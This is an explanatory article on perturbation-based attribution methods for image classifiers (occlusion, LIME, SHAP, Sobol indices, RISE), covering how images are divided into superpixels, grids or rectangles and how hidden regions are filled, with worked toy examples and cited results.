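# SHAP, LIME and Sobol indices: explaining an image classifier's decision by changing regions of the image

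## What it means to score the regions of an image

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list, which might include "tabby cat" and "tennis ball". The network that Zeiler and Fergus studied in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) is a standard example. It takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, computes a raw number called a logit for each class, and uses a softmax function to turn the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. An explanation deals with one class at a time, and the score is the probability or logit that the classifier gives that class.

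The score alone does not show which parts of the image it depends on, but LIME, SHAP and the Sobol attribution method are three ways to find out. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). Lundberg and Lee proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Fel, Cadène and colleagues proposed the Sobol method in *Look at the Variance!* (2021), adapting to images a statistical tool that engineers use to trace variation in a system's output back to its inputs. All three methods repeatedly hide parts of the image, record how the score changes, and produce an attribution map, which gives each pixel a number for its importance to the score.

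These methods are black-box, meaning that they need only the images submitted to the classifier and the scores it returns, not the network's weights or gradients (the derivatives of the score with respect to the pixels). Fel and colleagues point out that companies often use networks that a third party runs behind a web interface, where nothing else is available. The explanations are also local, meaning that each covers one image and one class, so a different class on the same image needs a new map. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) includes a photograph of two birds to which a standard network assigned "bird" at 100% and "person" at 39%. The map for "person" put most of the evidence on the left-hand bird, which locates the mistake within the image.

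### From pixels to regions

Scoring every pixel of an image takes many runs of the classifier. A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so there are 2^50,176 ways of switching them on and off, a number with more than 15,000 digits. Testing the pixels one by one reduces this to 50,176 runs, but *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues, 2026) reports that this can still take several hours for a single image. Testing patches of 5 by 5 pixels takes only about 2,000 runs but produces a coarser map.

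Scoring pixels individually has other problems besides the computation it takes. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently can act like an adversarial attack, in which slight changes in pixel values change the score a lot for reasons that have little to do with what the picture shows. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone could make sense of an explanation with thousands of separate weights. So all three methods score regions, which are sets of pixels hidden or shown together. A region may be a grid cell, a rectangle or a superpixel (a connected patch of similar pixels).

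The user first divides the image into regions. The method then generates masks, each a list with one value per region that sets how much of that region to show, and applies them to the image. The classifier scores every perturbed image, and the method finally combines the scores into one number per region.

Where a mask has the value m, it changes each pixel to m times the original plus (1 − m) times a replacement, such as grey or black. The region is unchanged at m = 1 and fully replaced at m = 0. LIME and SHAP use only these two values, while the Sobol method also uses values in between.

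The budget is the number of perturbed images the classifier processes for one explanation, and running them accounts for nearly all of the computation. Fel and colleagues used 3,936 runs per image for the Sobol method. Petsiuk and colleagues tested LIME with the 1,000 samples set in its published code. Even when pixels are grouped into regions, a budget of this size covers only a tiny fraction of the possible masks. The 11 by 11 grid in the Sobol paper has 121 cells, which gives about 2.7 × 10^36 on/off masks.

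In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) showed that 26 explanation methods, including LIME and SHAP, share much of this scheme. They described each method by three choices: how it removes a feature, which model output it uses, and how it summarises the results. The choices can be combined freely, and the researchers built more than 60 new methods by doing so. When two methods replace hidden regions differently, a difference between their maps may come from the replacement as much as from the method. *Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors* (2025), for instance, filled the hidden regions with the image's mean colour for LIME but blurred them for the Sobol method.

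The finished maps look more detailed than they are. A LIME map gives every pixel of a superpixel the same weight. The Sobol method computes 121 numbers on its 11 by 11 grid and then interpolates between them, so a smooth map of 50,176 pixels contains one measured value for roughly every 415 pixels. A bright spot on the corner of an eye therefore means only that the cell around it mattered. The map also doesn't show which property of the cell mattered, such as its colour or its outline. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, criticises attribution maps in general for giving the "where" and leaving out the "what". Some properties aren't confined to any region. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". Hiding superpixels cannot explain this classification, because the tone covers the whole image.

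### A classifier with three regions

An invented classifier, small enough to work out by hand, makes the differences between the methods visible. Its image shows a cat and has three regions: A and B are the two eyes, and C is an ear. A mask shows them to the degrees a, b and c, each between 0 and 1, and the score for "cat" is

f = 0.1 + 0.6(a + b − ab) + 0.2c

With everything hidden the score is 0.1. The ear adds up to 0.2, whatever happens elsewhere in the image. The eyes add up to 0.6 between them, and the term a + b − ab reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as either eye is fully visible, so a second eye adds nothing to the first. (Showing each eye at half strength gives 0.75 of the effect.) The eight on/off masks produce these scores:

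| A (eye) | B (eye) | C (ear) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

Nobody has the formula for a real network. A black-box method can only obtain rows of the table, and each row takes one run of the network.

### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest way to combine scores is occlusion, which hides one region at a time, leaving the rest unchanged, and records how far the score drops. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. They wanted to know whether their network located the object or relied on its surroundings. On a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and with the ball still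 in view, the most probable label became "tennis ball". Occlusion takes little compute, since n regions need only n + 1 runs, and its numbers are easy to read.

Hiding one region at a time fails on the three-region cat. The full image scores 0.9. Hiding either eye (A or B) leaves the score at 0.9, while hiding the ear (C) lowers it to 0.7. The drops are 0, 0 and 0.2, so by this test only the ear matters. Yet hiding both eyes lowers the score to 0.3, a drop of 0.6, which is three times the effect of hiding the ear.

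The problem was known before anyone applied it to images. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) illustrated it with the expression "1 OR 1". Masking either value leaves the result at 1, so masking one value at a time makes both seem irrelevant. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) showed the same problem in a tiny network with two inputs. They called it saturation, because once one input has pushed the output to its maximum, the other can't raise it further. They showed that the gradient is also zero there, so access to the network's internals does not automatically help. For images, Fel and colleagues give the example of a face where covering one eye or the mouth barely changes the score, but covering them together may change it a great deal.

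Using a bigger square partly solves this problem. Petsiuk and colleagues tested occlusion with a square of 64 by 64 pixels, which might well cover both eyes of a small cat at once. A bigger square will not help when the interchangeable parts are far apart, such as the front and back wheels of a car, and it blurs the map.

Marking both eyes is also not enough to show that a method works. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) describes a test with two patches, either of which is enough for the full output. One method, which optimises a mask to preserve the score, marked only one patch. Most of the others marked both, but some of those had also marked regions with no influence on the output, so they may have marked both patches only because they mark regions indiscriminately.

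### Hiding many regions at once

Occlusion leaves out the rows of the table in which several regions are hidden together. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that a sound explanation has to consider every subset of the features. Because the number of subsets doubles with each new feature, they used sampling. LIME, SHAP and the Sobol method also sample on images of realistic size, but they compute different quantities from the sampled scores.

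LIME fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to masks closest to the full image, and reports each region's slope in that formula. SHAP divides the difference between the score of the full image and the score with everything hidden among the regions, using a rule from game theory for fair shares. The Sobol method varies all the regions at random and reports the share of the resulting variance in the score due to each region.

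These are different quantities, and more computation would not make them converge. Sarpong and Commey (2026) say in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that every attribution method makes assumptions and that a map has meaning only relative to those assumptions. Every method also loses some information. According to *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), the common weakness of perturbation methods is that they usually reduce everything to one score per region. In the cat example, eight scores become three numbers, which cannot show that one eye can substitute for the other.

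### RISE, the usual comparison

Most tests of these methods include a fourth, RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), from Petsiuk and colleagues. They define the importance of a pixel as the average score over all random masks that leave the pixel visible. In practice they draw N masks, multiply each by the score it produced, add up the results and normalise:

importance of pixel p ≈ (sum over the N masks of score × mask value at p) ÷ (N × average mask value)

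Each mask starts as a 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, chosen at random with equal probability. Petsiuk and colleagues enlarge the grid to the size of the image with smooth interpolation, so that no sharp edges appear in the picture, and shift it by a random number of pixels. The shifts make the finished map vary from pixel to pixel, although no mask contains detail much finer than a cell of 32 by 32 pixels.

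On the three-region cat, with on/off masks and no interpolation, the table gives the exact RISE scores. The four rows that show A average 0.8, as do the four that show B, and the four that show C average 0.75. RISE therefore ranks the eyes narrowly above the ear, whereas occlusion wrongly ranked the ear higher. A patch of background with no effect would score 0.65, the average of all eight rows, rather than zero, so a RISE score is informative only when compared with others in the same map.

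Sampling noise can easily hide a small difference between two regions' scores. For the cat, the standard error of the difference between an eye and the ear is about 0.97 divided by the square root of N, the number of masks. With 100 masks the error is about 0.1, twice the true difference of 0.05. Reducing it to half the true difference takes about 1,500 masks. The error is this large partly because the formula divides by the number of masks expected to show a region rather than the number that did.

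Real images need more masks. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another, and still found background noise in some maps, which they attributed partly to sampling. *GeoXplain* (2026), which applied RISE to weather models, measured how the number of masks affects the maps. The average correlation between maps from independent draws of masks rose from about 0.06 with 32 masks to 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered only nine cases and used weather fields rather than photographs, but the increase is what the arithmetic predicts. RISE is still used as a reference because it assumes so little about the network. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used it, with 4,000 masks, as the neutral control for judging methods tailored to particular architectures.

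A RISE average, a LIME slope and a share of variance are in different units, so researchers often compare maps by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which each map ranks the regions. It is 1 when the two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when they have no consistent relation. For occlusion and RISE on the three-region cat it is −1, because one ranks the ear above the two eyes and the other ranks it below them. Disagreements in practice are milder but substantial. Sarpong and Commey cite a study of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

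## Dividing the image: SLIC superpixels, grids and nested rectangles

Every number in an attribution map belongs to a region, so the choice of regions limits what any of the three methods can find. It can also change which parts seem to matter, even though the classifier and the image stay the same. If we put both eyes of the three-region cat in one region, occlusion gives the correct values, 0.6 for the eyes and 0.2 for the ear. It gave each eye 0 when they were separate. If we instead join eye A to the ear and leave eye B separate, hiding the joint region lowers the score by 0.2, and hiding eye B doesn't lower it at all.

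LIME usually works with superpixels, the Sobol method with a fixed grid, and SHAP's image explainer with rectangles that it repeatedly cuts in half. These choices are mostly conventions of the published software. LIME can also use a grid without any change to its mathematics, and SHAP can use superpixels.

### How SLIC builds superpixels

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is among the most common superpixel algorithms. In *SLIC Superpixels Compared to State-of-the-art Superpixel Methods*, Achanta, Shaji and colleagues (2011) adapted it from k-means. K-means is a clustering procedure that alternates between assigning each point to its nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its assigned points. SLIC treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates. Two give its position in the image and three give its colour in CIELAB, a colour space where the distance between two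 colours roughly matches how different they look.

The user asks for K superpixels. In an image of N pixels, the algorithm places the starting centres on a regular grid with spacing

S = √(N/K)

For 50 superpixels on a 224 by 224 image, the spacing between centres is S = √(50,176/50), or about 32 pixels. Each centre then moves to the point in the 3 by 3 block around it where the colour changes least, which keeps it off edges and noisy pixels.

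The distance between a pixel and a centre combines colour and position:

D = √(d_c² + m² × (d_s/S)²)

Here d_c is the difference in colour, d_s is the distance across the image in pixels, and m is the compactness setting. Dividing d_s by S keeps the balance between colour and position the same for superpixels of any size. Without this division, position would dominate in large superpixels and colour in small ones.

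Suppose two centres are 32 pixels apart and a pixel lies on the line between them. It is 12 pixels from the first centre, with a colour difference of 10, and 20 pixels from the second, with a colour difference of 3. At a compactness of m = 10, the combined distances are 10.7 and 6.9, so the pixel joins the second centre, which is further away but closer in colour. At m = 40 they are 18.0 and 25.2, so it joins the first. A low compactness therefore gives ragged superpixels that follow edges, and raising it makes them more square.

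SLIC compares each centre only with the pixels in a 2S by 2S window around it, here 64 by 64. Ordinary k-means would compare every pixel with all 50 centres, whereas SLIC typically compares it with fewer than eight. The running time therefore grows with the number of pixels and hardly depends on K. Once every pixel has a centre, SLIC moves each centre to the average position and colour of its pixels and repeats the assignment. Achanta and colleagues found that ten rounds are enough for most images.

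These steps can leave a superpixel in separate pieces. A few pixels of matching colour may lie across a whisker from the rest of their superpixel. A final pass finds these stray pixels and assigns them to a neighbouring superpixel.

### Why 50 requested segments may not give 50

Most Python users run SLIC through scikit-image, an open-source image-processing library. Its documentation describes the requested number of segments as approximate. One reason is that the starting grid of centres must have a whole number of rows and columns. At a spacing of 32 pixels, a 224 by 224 image has room for 49 centres, in 7 rows of 7.

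The final pass changes the number of superpixels much more. By default, scikit-image's version merges any connected piece smaller than half the expected size into a neighbour and limits pieces to three times the expected size. In scikit-image's example *Comparison of segmentation and superpixel algorithms*, SLIC is set to produce 250 segments for a portrait of an astronaut and returns 196. The picture is 256 pixels square and its starting grid has 16 by 16 = 256 centres, so about 60 centres ended up without a superpixel of their own.

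The minimum size can prevent a small feature from getting its own superpixel. With 50 segments on a 224 by 224 image, the expected size is about 1,000 pixels, and SLIC merges pieces smaller than about 500 pixels into a neighbour. A round eye 20 pixels across covers only 314 pixels, so it will share a superpixel, and therefore a score, with some of the surrounding fur, however distinct its colour. Asking for 150 segments lowers the limit to about 170 pixels, which is small enough for the eye to have its own superpixel.

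No single compactness value suits every image either. Achanta and colleagues give 1 to 40 as the usable range and 10 as the default. The scikit-image documentation says the right value depends strongly on the image's contrast and the shapes in it, and recommends trying powers of ten from 0.01 to 100 before refining. Reproducing a map therefore requires knowing the compactness and the number of segments both requested and returned.

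### Quickshift, LIME's default

By default, LIME divides images with an older algorithm, quickshift, as Garreau (2022) notes in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*. Quickshift also places pixels in a five-dimensional space of position and colour, but it has no centres. It first estimates the density of pixels around each pixel in that space. It then links every pixel to its nearest neighbour of higher density and deletes links longer than a set maximum. Each group of pixels that remains connected forms a superpixel around a local peak in density.

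In quickshift, the user sets the width of the density estimate (5 by default in scikit-image) and the maximum link length (10), but neither setting fixes the number of superpixels. Garreau proved that doubling both cuts the number to roughly a quarter in flat areas of an image, and checked this on real photographs. On the astronaut portrait, quickshift returned 695 segments, compared with 196 from SLIC.

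Flat areas cause the most trouble, because quickshift splits them even though they contain nothing to separate. Garreau shows a photograph in which quickshift splits one nearly uniform patch into 56 superpixels. Garreau's analysis predicts about one superpixel for every 314 pixels of flat surface at the default settings. A blank wall filling a 224 by 224 image would be split into roughly 160 superpixels, each needing its own score.

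SLIC and quickshift find edges about equally well. Achanta and colleagues compared superpixel borders with outlines that people had drawn on 300 photographs. With about 500 superpixels per photograph, 82% of the drawn edges lay within two pixels of a SLIC border and 79% within two pixels of a quickshift border. Those superpixels averaged about 310 pixels, less than a third of the size they have when an explanation divides a 224 by 224 image into 50, and larger superpixels miss more edges because they have fewer borders. SLIC took 0.36 seconds to segment a small image and quickshift took 4.66, but an explanation needs only one segmentation, and the thousands of classifier runs that follow usually take far longer.

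### Grids and nested rectangles

The Sobol method's grid does not depend on what is in the picture. On a 224 by 224 image, each of its 121 cells is about 20 pixels wide, and a grid line may run through an eye. But the number of regions is known in advance, the regions are all the same size, and each cell covers the same place in every image. Maps of different images are therefore easy to compare or average. This is not possible with superpixels, because a superpixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

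SHAP's image explainer also ignores the content at first, but it can adjust the size of its regions. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, describe the procedure. It starts with the whole image as one rectangle and cuts it in half across its longest side. It then repeatedly picks the rectangle with the largest total share of the score and halves that one, until the budget runs out. The result is a fine division where the score seems to come from and a coarse one elsewhere. (The shares are Owen values, a relative of Shapley values suited to nested groups.)

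Six cuts reduce a 224 by 224 pixel image to rectangles of 28 by 28 pixels, somewhat smaller than the average superpixel when SLIC divides the image into 50. If every rectangle is cut at every level, the number of classifier runs grows as 4 to the power of the number of levels. Cutting only the promising rectangles avoids most of these runs, but the saving depends on how accurately the early scores identify the important rectangles.

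The positions of the cuts are also fixed. The first runs through the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject. If it passes through the cat's eye, no rectangle smaller than the whole image will contain the whole eye. Rashid and colleagues replace the rectangles with nested regions that follow colour and shape, so that it takes fewer cuts to isolate an object. They criticise LIME because it cannot refine superpixels that fit the object badly, though its superpixels may fit better than rectangles from the start.

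### Too few regions and too many

With too few regions, the object and its background share a score. If one region contained the cat's whole head and a piece of sofa, it would get the entire 0.8 difference between the full image and the hidden one, and the map would show the sofa as brightly as the eyes. A viewer could easily conclude that the classifier uses the sofa to recognise cats.

Too many regions cause a different problem, since each one has little effect alone. Suppose a finer division cuts the ear into ten pieces that contribute equally. Hiding one lowers the score by 0.02, which is easily lost in the variation from hiding other regions at random. In a real network the effect may be smaller still. If a classifier can recognise an eye from nine tenths of it, its score won't change when the last tenth is hidden. This is the same redundancy that made occlusion misleading with two eyes,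 but within a single eye.

More regions also mean more numbers to estimate with the same budget. LIME's linear formula has one slope per region, plus a constant. With the 695 quickshift segments of the astronaut portrait and a budget of 1,000 perturbed images, it would have to estimate 696 numbers from 1,000 scores. With 50 segments, there would be about 20 scores for each number. When Rashid and colleagues tested LIME, they allowed one segment for every five runs, which gave 20 segments for a budget of 100 and 200 for a budget of 1,000.

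No single number of regions suits every image, because the right region size depends on the size of the features the classifier uses, and the explanation is meant to find those features. Fifty is a realistic choice for SLIC, and the comparison of explanations for deepfake detectors used it.

### A test on scanned documents

Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, measured the effect of changing only how the image is divided. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on 320,000 scanned pages from a public collection with 16 categories. They used LIME to explain its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, three similar-looking categories that the network often confused. They hid regions by painting them black and varied the number of perturbed images from 100 to 8,000.

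Besides SLIC and quickshift, the comparison included a plain 4 by 4 grid and regions made from text boxes, the rectangles that text-recognition software draws around text. Some versions kept the text boxes and cut the rest of the page into a grid. Repeatability in the table is the average Spearman correlation between runs that differed only in their random masks. Fit is the share of the variation in scores that LIME's linear formula accounts for (R²). The insertion score is the classifier's average score as the regions are added to a black page, from most to least important. The deletion score is its average score as they are removed in the same order. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score.

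| Regions | Repeatability | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Text boxes, rest in a 4 by 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
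| Text boxes, rest in a 30 by 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

(For the 4 by 4 grid, the paper's text gives a deletion score of 0.389 where its table has 0.126.)

Telnoff and colleagues conclude that explanations of documents need regions that match document structure. Their results suggest that repeatability depends at least as much on the number of regions. The plain grid uses no information about documents, yet it had the highest repeatability, with only 16 regions to rank. Adding ever finer grids around the same text boxes lowered repeatability step by step, from 0.843 to 0.615. High repeatability is also easy to get by making regions so large that the map is useless. A 16-region map can't locate anything smaller than a sixteenth of the page.

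The insertion and deletion scores favour the text boxes more clearly, but turning the rest of the page into one extra region cut the insertion score from 0.764 to 0.179. This is most likely because hiding that region paints nearly all the white paper black. If so, the scores differ between divisions partly because each division lets LIME black out different parts of the page.

The strongest argument for the text boxes comes from a check on a known flaw in the collection. Many of its pages carry identification codes that differ by category, and networks learn to classify pages by these codes instead of by layout. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work which found that the codes affect 25% to 50% of predictions. On 60 pages they checked by hand, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region in 15. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions on only five of those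 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. A SLIC superpixel that contains a small code also contains the blank paper around it, which dilutes the code's effect.

Someone who looked only at the SLIC maps would probably have missed the flaw. How much better the text boxes are than SLIC is less certain, because the 15 pages are the ones where the text boxes had succeeded. Telnoff and colleagues do not report how often SLIC ranked a code first when the text boxes did not.

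### Regions drawn by people and by neural networks

A person can also mark out meaningful regions. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) presents a version of LIME in which the user outlines an object on the screen or uploads an existing outline, such as a radiologist's marking of a lesion. The program then divides the inside and the outside separately, into as many superpixels as the user wants, so that no superpixel crosses the outline. In one of the paper's examples, standard LIME had divided a skin lesion into just two parts and the healthy skin around it into many small ones, whereas a dermatologist would need the lesion divided more finely than the skin around it.

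The LIMEcraft paper tested its tool on ten images of handwritten digits by adding noise and measuring how much the maps changed. Under heavy noise, the maps with a hand-drawn outline changed less than LIME's, and under light noise the two were similar. The design nearly guarantees this result, since the outline stayed fixed while LIME had to find its regions again in the noisy image. In a study with 20 users, LIMEcraft got better ratings than LIME on every question. The users valued the freedom to choose regions most, but were divided on whether they would use the tool in future.

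Hryniewska and colleagues also identify the main risk, which is that people don't mark what they overlook or don't expect to matter. A doctor who misses a lesion, for example, will not outline it. This is a serious weakness in a method meant to reveal surprises, since few people would think to outline an identification code in the corner of an invoice.

Some researchers have replaced SLIC and quickshift with Segment Anything, a neural network that outlines objects automatically. It was trained on a very large collection of outlined objects and can separate a dog from the rug it lies on even when their colours match. Rashid and colleagues tried it as a source of regions for LIME and found that it improved on quickshift but took much longer. The regions still stay fixed once the scoring begins, which is LIME's basic limitation.

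### Should regions follow objects?

One argument for object-shaped regions is that readers can understand and check "the classifier relied on the dog's ear" more easily than a score for the cell in row 4, column 7. Rashid and colleagues showed 20 people four images each and asked them to rank four maps of the same prediction by how much they helped in understanding it. Their own version of SHAP, with regions that follow colour and shape, came first in 51% of the rankings, while SHAP with rectangles came first in 6%. But following edges in the image is not enough to make a map popular. LIME with quickshift superpixels came first in only 10% of the rankings, while Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internals and produces a smooth blur without outlines, came first in 33%.

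A preference for a map also doesn't show that the map is right, because the participants saw the picture and the maps but had no independent knowledge of what the network had used. A map that neatly covers the dog looks convincing because that is where people look to recognise a dog.

Classifiers often use something else, and the document network, for example, used codes. When Hryniewska and colleagues digitally removed the hairs from a photograph of a harmless mole, the probability their classifier gave to the correct class fell from 55% to 34%, and melanoma became the most likely class. The edit may have left traces of its own, but the lesion was still there. An explanation that treated the lesion as one region and the skin as another could not have singled out the hairs.

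The same doubt applies to tests that score a map by its overlap with the object's outline. A method whose regions already follow outlines has an advantage on these tests, whatever the classifier is doing. Rashid and colleagues accept that what a network has learned may not match the outline. They argue that the score is still fair because every method is scored against the same outlines, but that doesn't remove the advantage. When they explained a Swin transformer, a more recent type of image network, the other methods' maps gave a lot of weight to the background and theirs did not. They count this as a success, but it is one only if the network ignored the background.

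Superpixels also make it hard to attribute a decision to an outline. If a classifier recognises a cat by the outline of its ear, that outline lies on the border between the ear's superpixel and that of the wall behind it. Hiding either superpixel alters the outline, so the explanation gives the wall part of the credit. A grid cell placed across the edge would contain the whole outline.

Object-shaped regions are therefore a guess about what the classifier uses, which helps when the guess is right, as it was with the text boxes for the codes. A plain grid makes no such guess, but it cuts through objects. Running LIME again with different regions needs only more computation, and a finding that appears with both superpixels and a grid deserves more trust than one that depends on the choice. Both divisions leave open what should fill a region when the method hides it. Superpixels add a further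 problem because an ear-shaped superpixel painted grey is still shaped like an ear.

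## What to put in place of a hidden region: blur, mean colour, black or invented content

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so a method that hides a region must fill it with something, and the classifier scores that filling along with the rest of the image. Every attribution therefore measures a region's effect relative to its replacement. The ear of the three-region cat adds 0.2 to the score compared with the replacement used, and a different replacement could give a different number.

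Suppose the replacement is a light blur that wipes out the ear but leaves each eye half recognisable. Hiding both eyes then sets a and b to 0.5 instead of 0, so a + b − ab is 0.75 and the score drops by 0.15, from 0.9 to 0.75. Hiding the ear lowers the score by 0.2, so the ear looks more important than both eyes together, even though removing the eyes completely would lower the score to 0.3.

### The replacements in the published software

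By default, LIME paints each hidden superpixel in its own mean colour, so a tabby's ear becomes a flat brown patch (Lindl, Chaves and Garreau, 2026, *Inpainting Insights*). Many researchers instead use one colour for every hidden region, such as black or a mid-grey. The usual grey is the average colour of ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train most standard classifiers.

SHAP's documentation lists several ways to fill a hidden region: a fixed set of pixel values, a blur and two kinds of inpainting (filling a hole from its surroundings). The package's tutorial, *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, sets the blur to "blur(128,128)". This box average replaces each pixel with the plain average of a 128 by 128 pixel window around it. On a 224 by 224 image, one window covers a third of the picture. Moving the window sideways by one pixel changes one of its 128 columns, so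 neighbouring pixels in the blurred image differ by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255, and the blur removes every sharp edge. A black eye 20 pixels across fills about 2% of the window. If the fur around it has a brightness of 200, the blur changes the eye's centre from 0 to about 196.

The window size is in pixels, so the same setting blurs a larger image much less. At 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, the window covers only 1.6% of the picture. Attribench, another explanation package, avoids this by setting the window as a fraction of the image's height. Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations, has a default window of 15 pixels. That window fits inside the 20-pixel eye, so the centre of the eye stays black. The word "blur" in a paper's methods section can therefore refer to any result from a softened eye to one that is no longer visible.

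SHAP's inpainting options come from OpenCV, an open-source image library. One uses an algorithm by Alexandru Telea that fills the hole from the edge inwards. According to Packt's *Image inpainting using OpenCV*, each missing pixel becomes a weighted average of the known pixels nearby, with the closest ones counting most. The other option uses equations from fluid dynamics to continue lines of equal brightness into the hole. Neither uses any knowledge of what cats look like. OpenCV's *Inpainting* page suggests using them to remove dust and scratches from scanned photos, but producing an explanation may involve hiding half the picture. Pyheal's developers, who reimplemented Telea's algorithm, warn of a "half-blurring half-stretching effect" on large holes.

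Inpainting is also slow, because each mask leaves a different hole to fill, whereas SHAP can blur the image once and paste in the parts each mask hides. The log in SHAP's tutorial shows 3.4 seconds per image with Telea's inpainting algorithm and a limit of 100 classifier runs, and 5.9 seconds with blur and a limit of 5,000.

The Sobol method uses mask values between 0 and 1 to fade each cell towards a constant μ, typically 0 (black). The faded image is x·M + (1 − M)·μ, where x is the original image and M the mask. With μ = 0 and M = 0.5, a pixel of brightness 200 falls to 100, but one of brightness 10 falls only to 5, so the fade hardly alters dark areas. Fel and colleagues call this fade "Inpainting", although it doesn't use the surrounding pixels to fill the cell.

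The Sobol method can also blur each cell by a varying amount, a technique from Fong and Vedaldi's *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017). There the mask controls the width of a Gaussian blur, a weighted average in which nearby pixels count most. The maximum standard deviation is 10 pixels, against about 37 for SHAP's 128-pixel box. (The printed formula blurs most where the mask is 1, although in the same paper's formula for a constant fill, 1 means fully visible.)

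### When a region resembles its replacement

A uniformly coloured region can matter a great deal and still score zero. Take an invented classifier whose score for "ski slope" is 0.2 + 0.6 × (average brightness of the lower half of the image ÷ 240). In a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the lower half is snow with a brightness of 240 and the upper half is forest with a brightness of 80. The score is 0.8. Hiding the whole lower half gives these results:

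| Replacement | Brightness of lower half | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| The region's mean colour | 240 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 128-pixel box blur | 217 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Mid-grey | 120 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Telea's inpainting | 80 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Black | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

LIME's default replaces the snow with its mean colour, which is the colour it already had, so nothing changes. Blurring darkens only a strip below the horizon, where the blur window includes some forest. Inpainting has a large effect here because the hole borders only on forest, but if the method hid a small patch in the middle of the slope, the algorithm would fill it with snow and the score would not drop. Black gives the largest drop, though it would change nothing on a black cat's coat. Reliance on snow is a realistic worry, since Ribeiro and colleagues built a classifier that used it to distinguish wolves from huskies.

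Blur removes texture and edges but keeps a region's average colour and the coarse layout of the picture. *Hide and Seek* (2026), which tests explanations by hiding whole concepts in an image, notes that colour also leaks in from outside the hidden area, because the software blurs the full image before cutting out the part it needs. One alternative in the paper is to fill the area with random noise and blur that, which leaves a smooth patch containing nothing of the original. A map made with ordinary blur shows where the classifier relies on fine detail, so it is more useful when the classifier recognises tigers by their stripes than when it recognises ski slopes by their whiteness.

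Classifiers can often still recognise an image when it is blurred. Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, blurred 2,000 whole photographs with a standard deviation of 10 pixels. The average probability of the correct class was still 0.32, compared with 0.001 for guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. This affects SHAP because it divides the difference in score between the full image and the fully hidden one among the regions. If the full image scored 0.9 and its blurred version 0.32, the regions would share only 0.58, and the map would not show where the other 0.32 came from.

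Agarwal and Nguyen also took 1,000 photographs of birds, replaced the bird in each and tested whether a standard network, Inception-v3, could identify the species. It was right on 92.3% of the originals, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with the bird grey and 4.4% with noise. When another neural network filled the gap with invented background, Inception-v3 was right on 8.9%. Some correct answers may come from the habitat, which every version left in place. Blur, grey and noise also leave the bird's outline visible, and blur leaves its colours too. Accuracy was lowest with noise, but the noise may itself disrupt the classifier, so this doesn't show that noise removes the bird most cleanly.

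Whatever colour fills a hidden region, its outline can still reveal what was there. Lindl and colleagues ran LIME on a photograph of a sticking plaster with eight fixed-colour replacements, including black, the mean colour of the whole image and the mean colour of the neighbouring superpixels. LIME didn't rank the plaster as the most important region with any of them. In general, they blame such failures on replacement colours that are too close to the original and on superpixels whose shape gives away their content.

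### Pictures unlike any in the training set

A strong replacement such as black or grey has a different problem, because a photograph with 25 grey patches is unlike anything in the classifier's training data. Researchers call such pictures out-of-distribution. The classifier's score may fall because the hidden regions mattered or because the picture is strange, and the score alone is not enough to tell which.

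Agarwal and Nguyen describe a network that recognised a freight car with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391. Greying out random superpixels of the background, with the car still in view, lowered it to 0.003. Read literally, these numbers would mean that the background matters more than the car.

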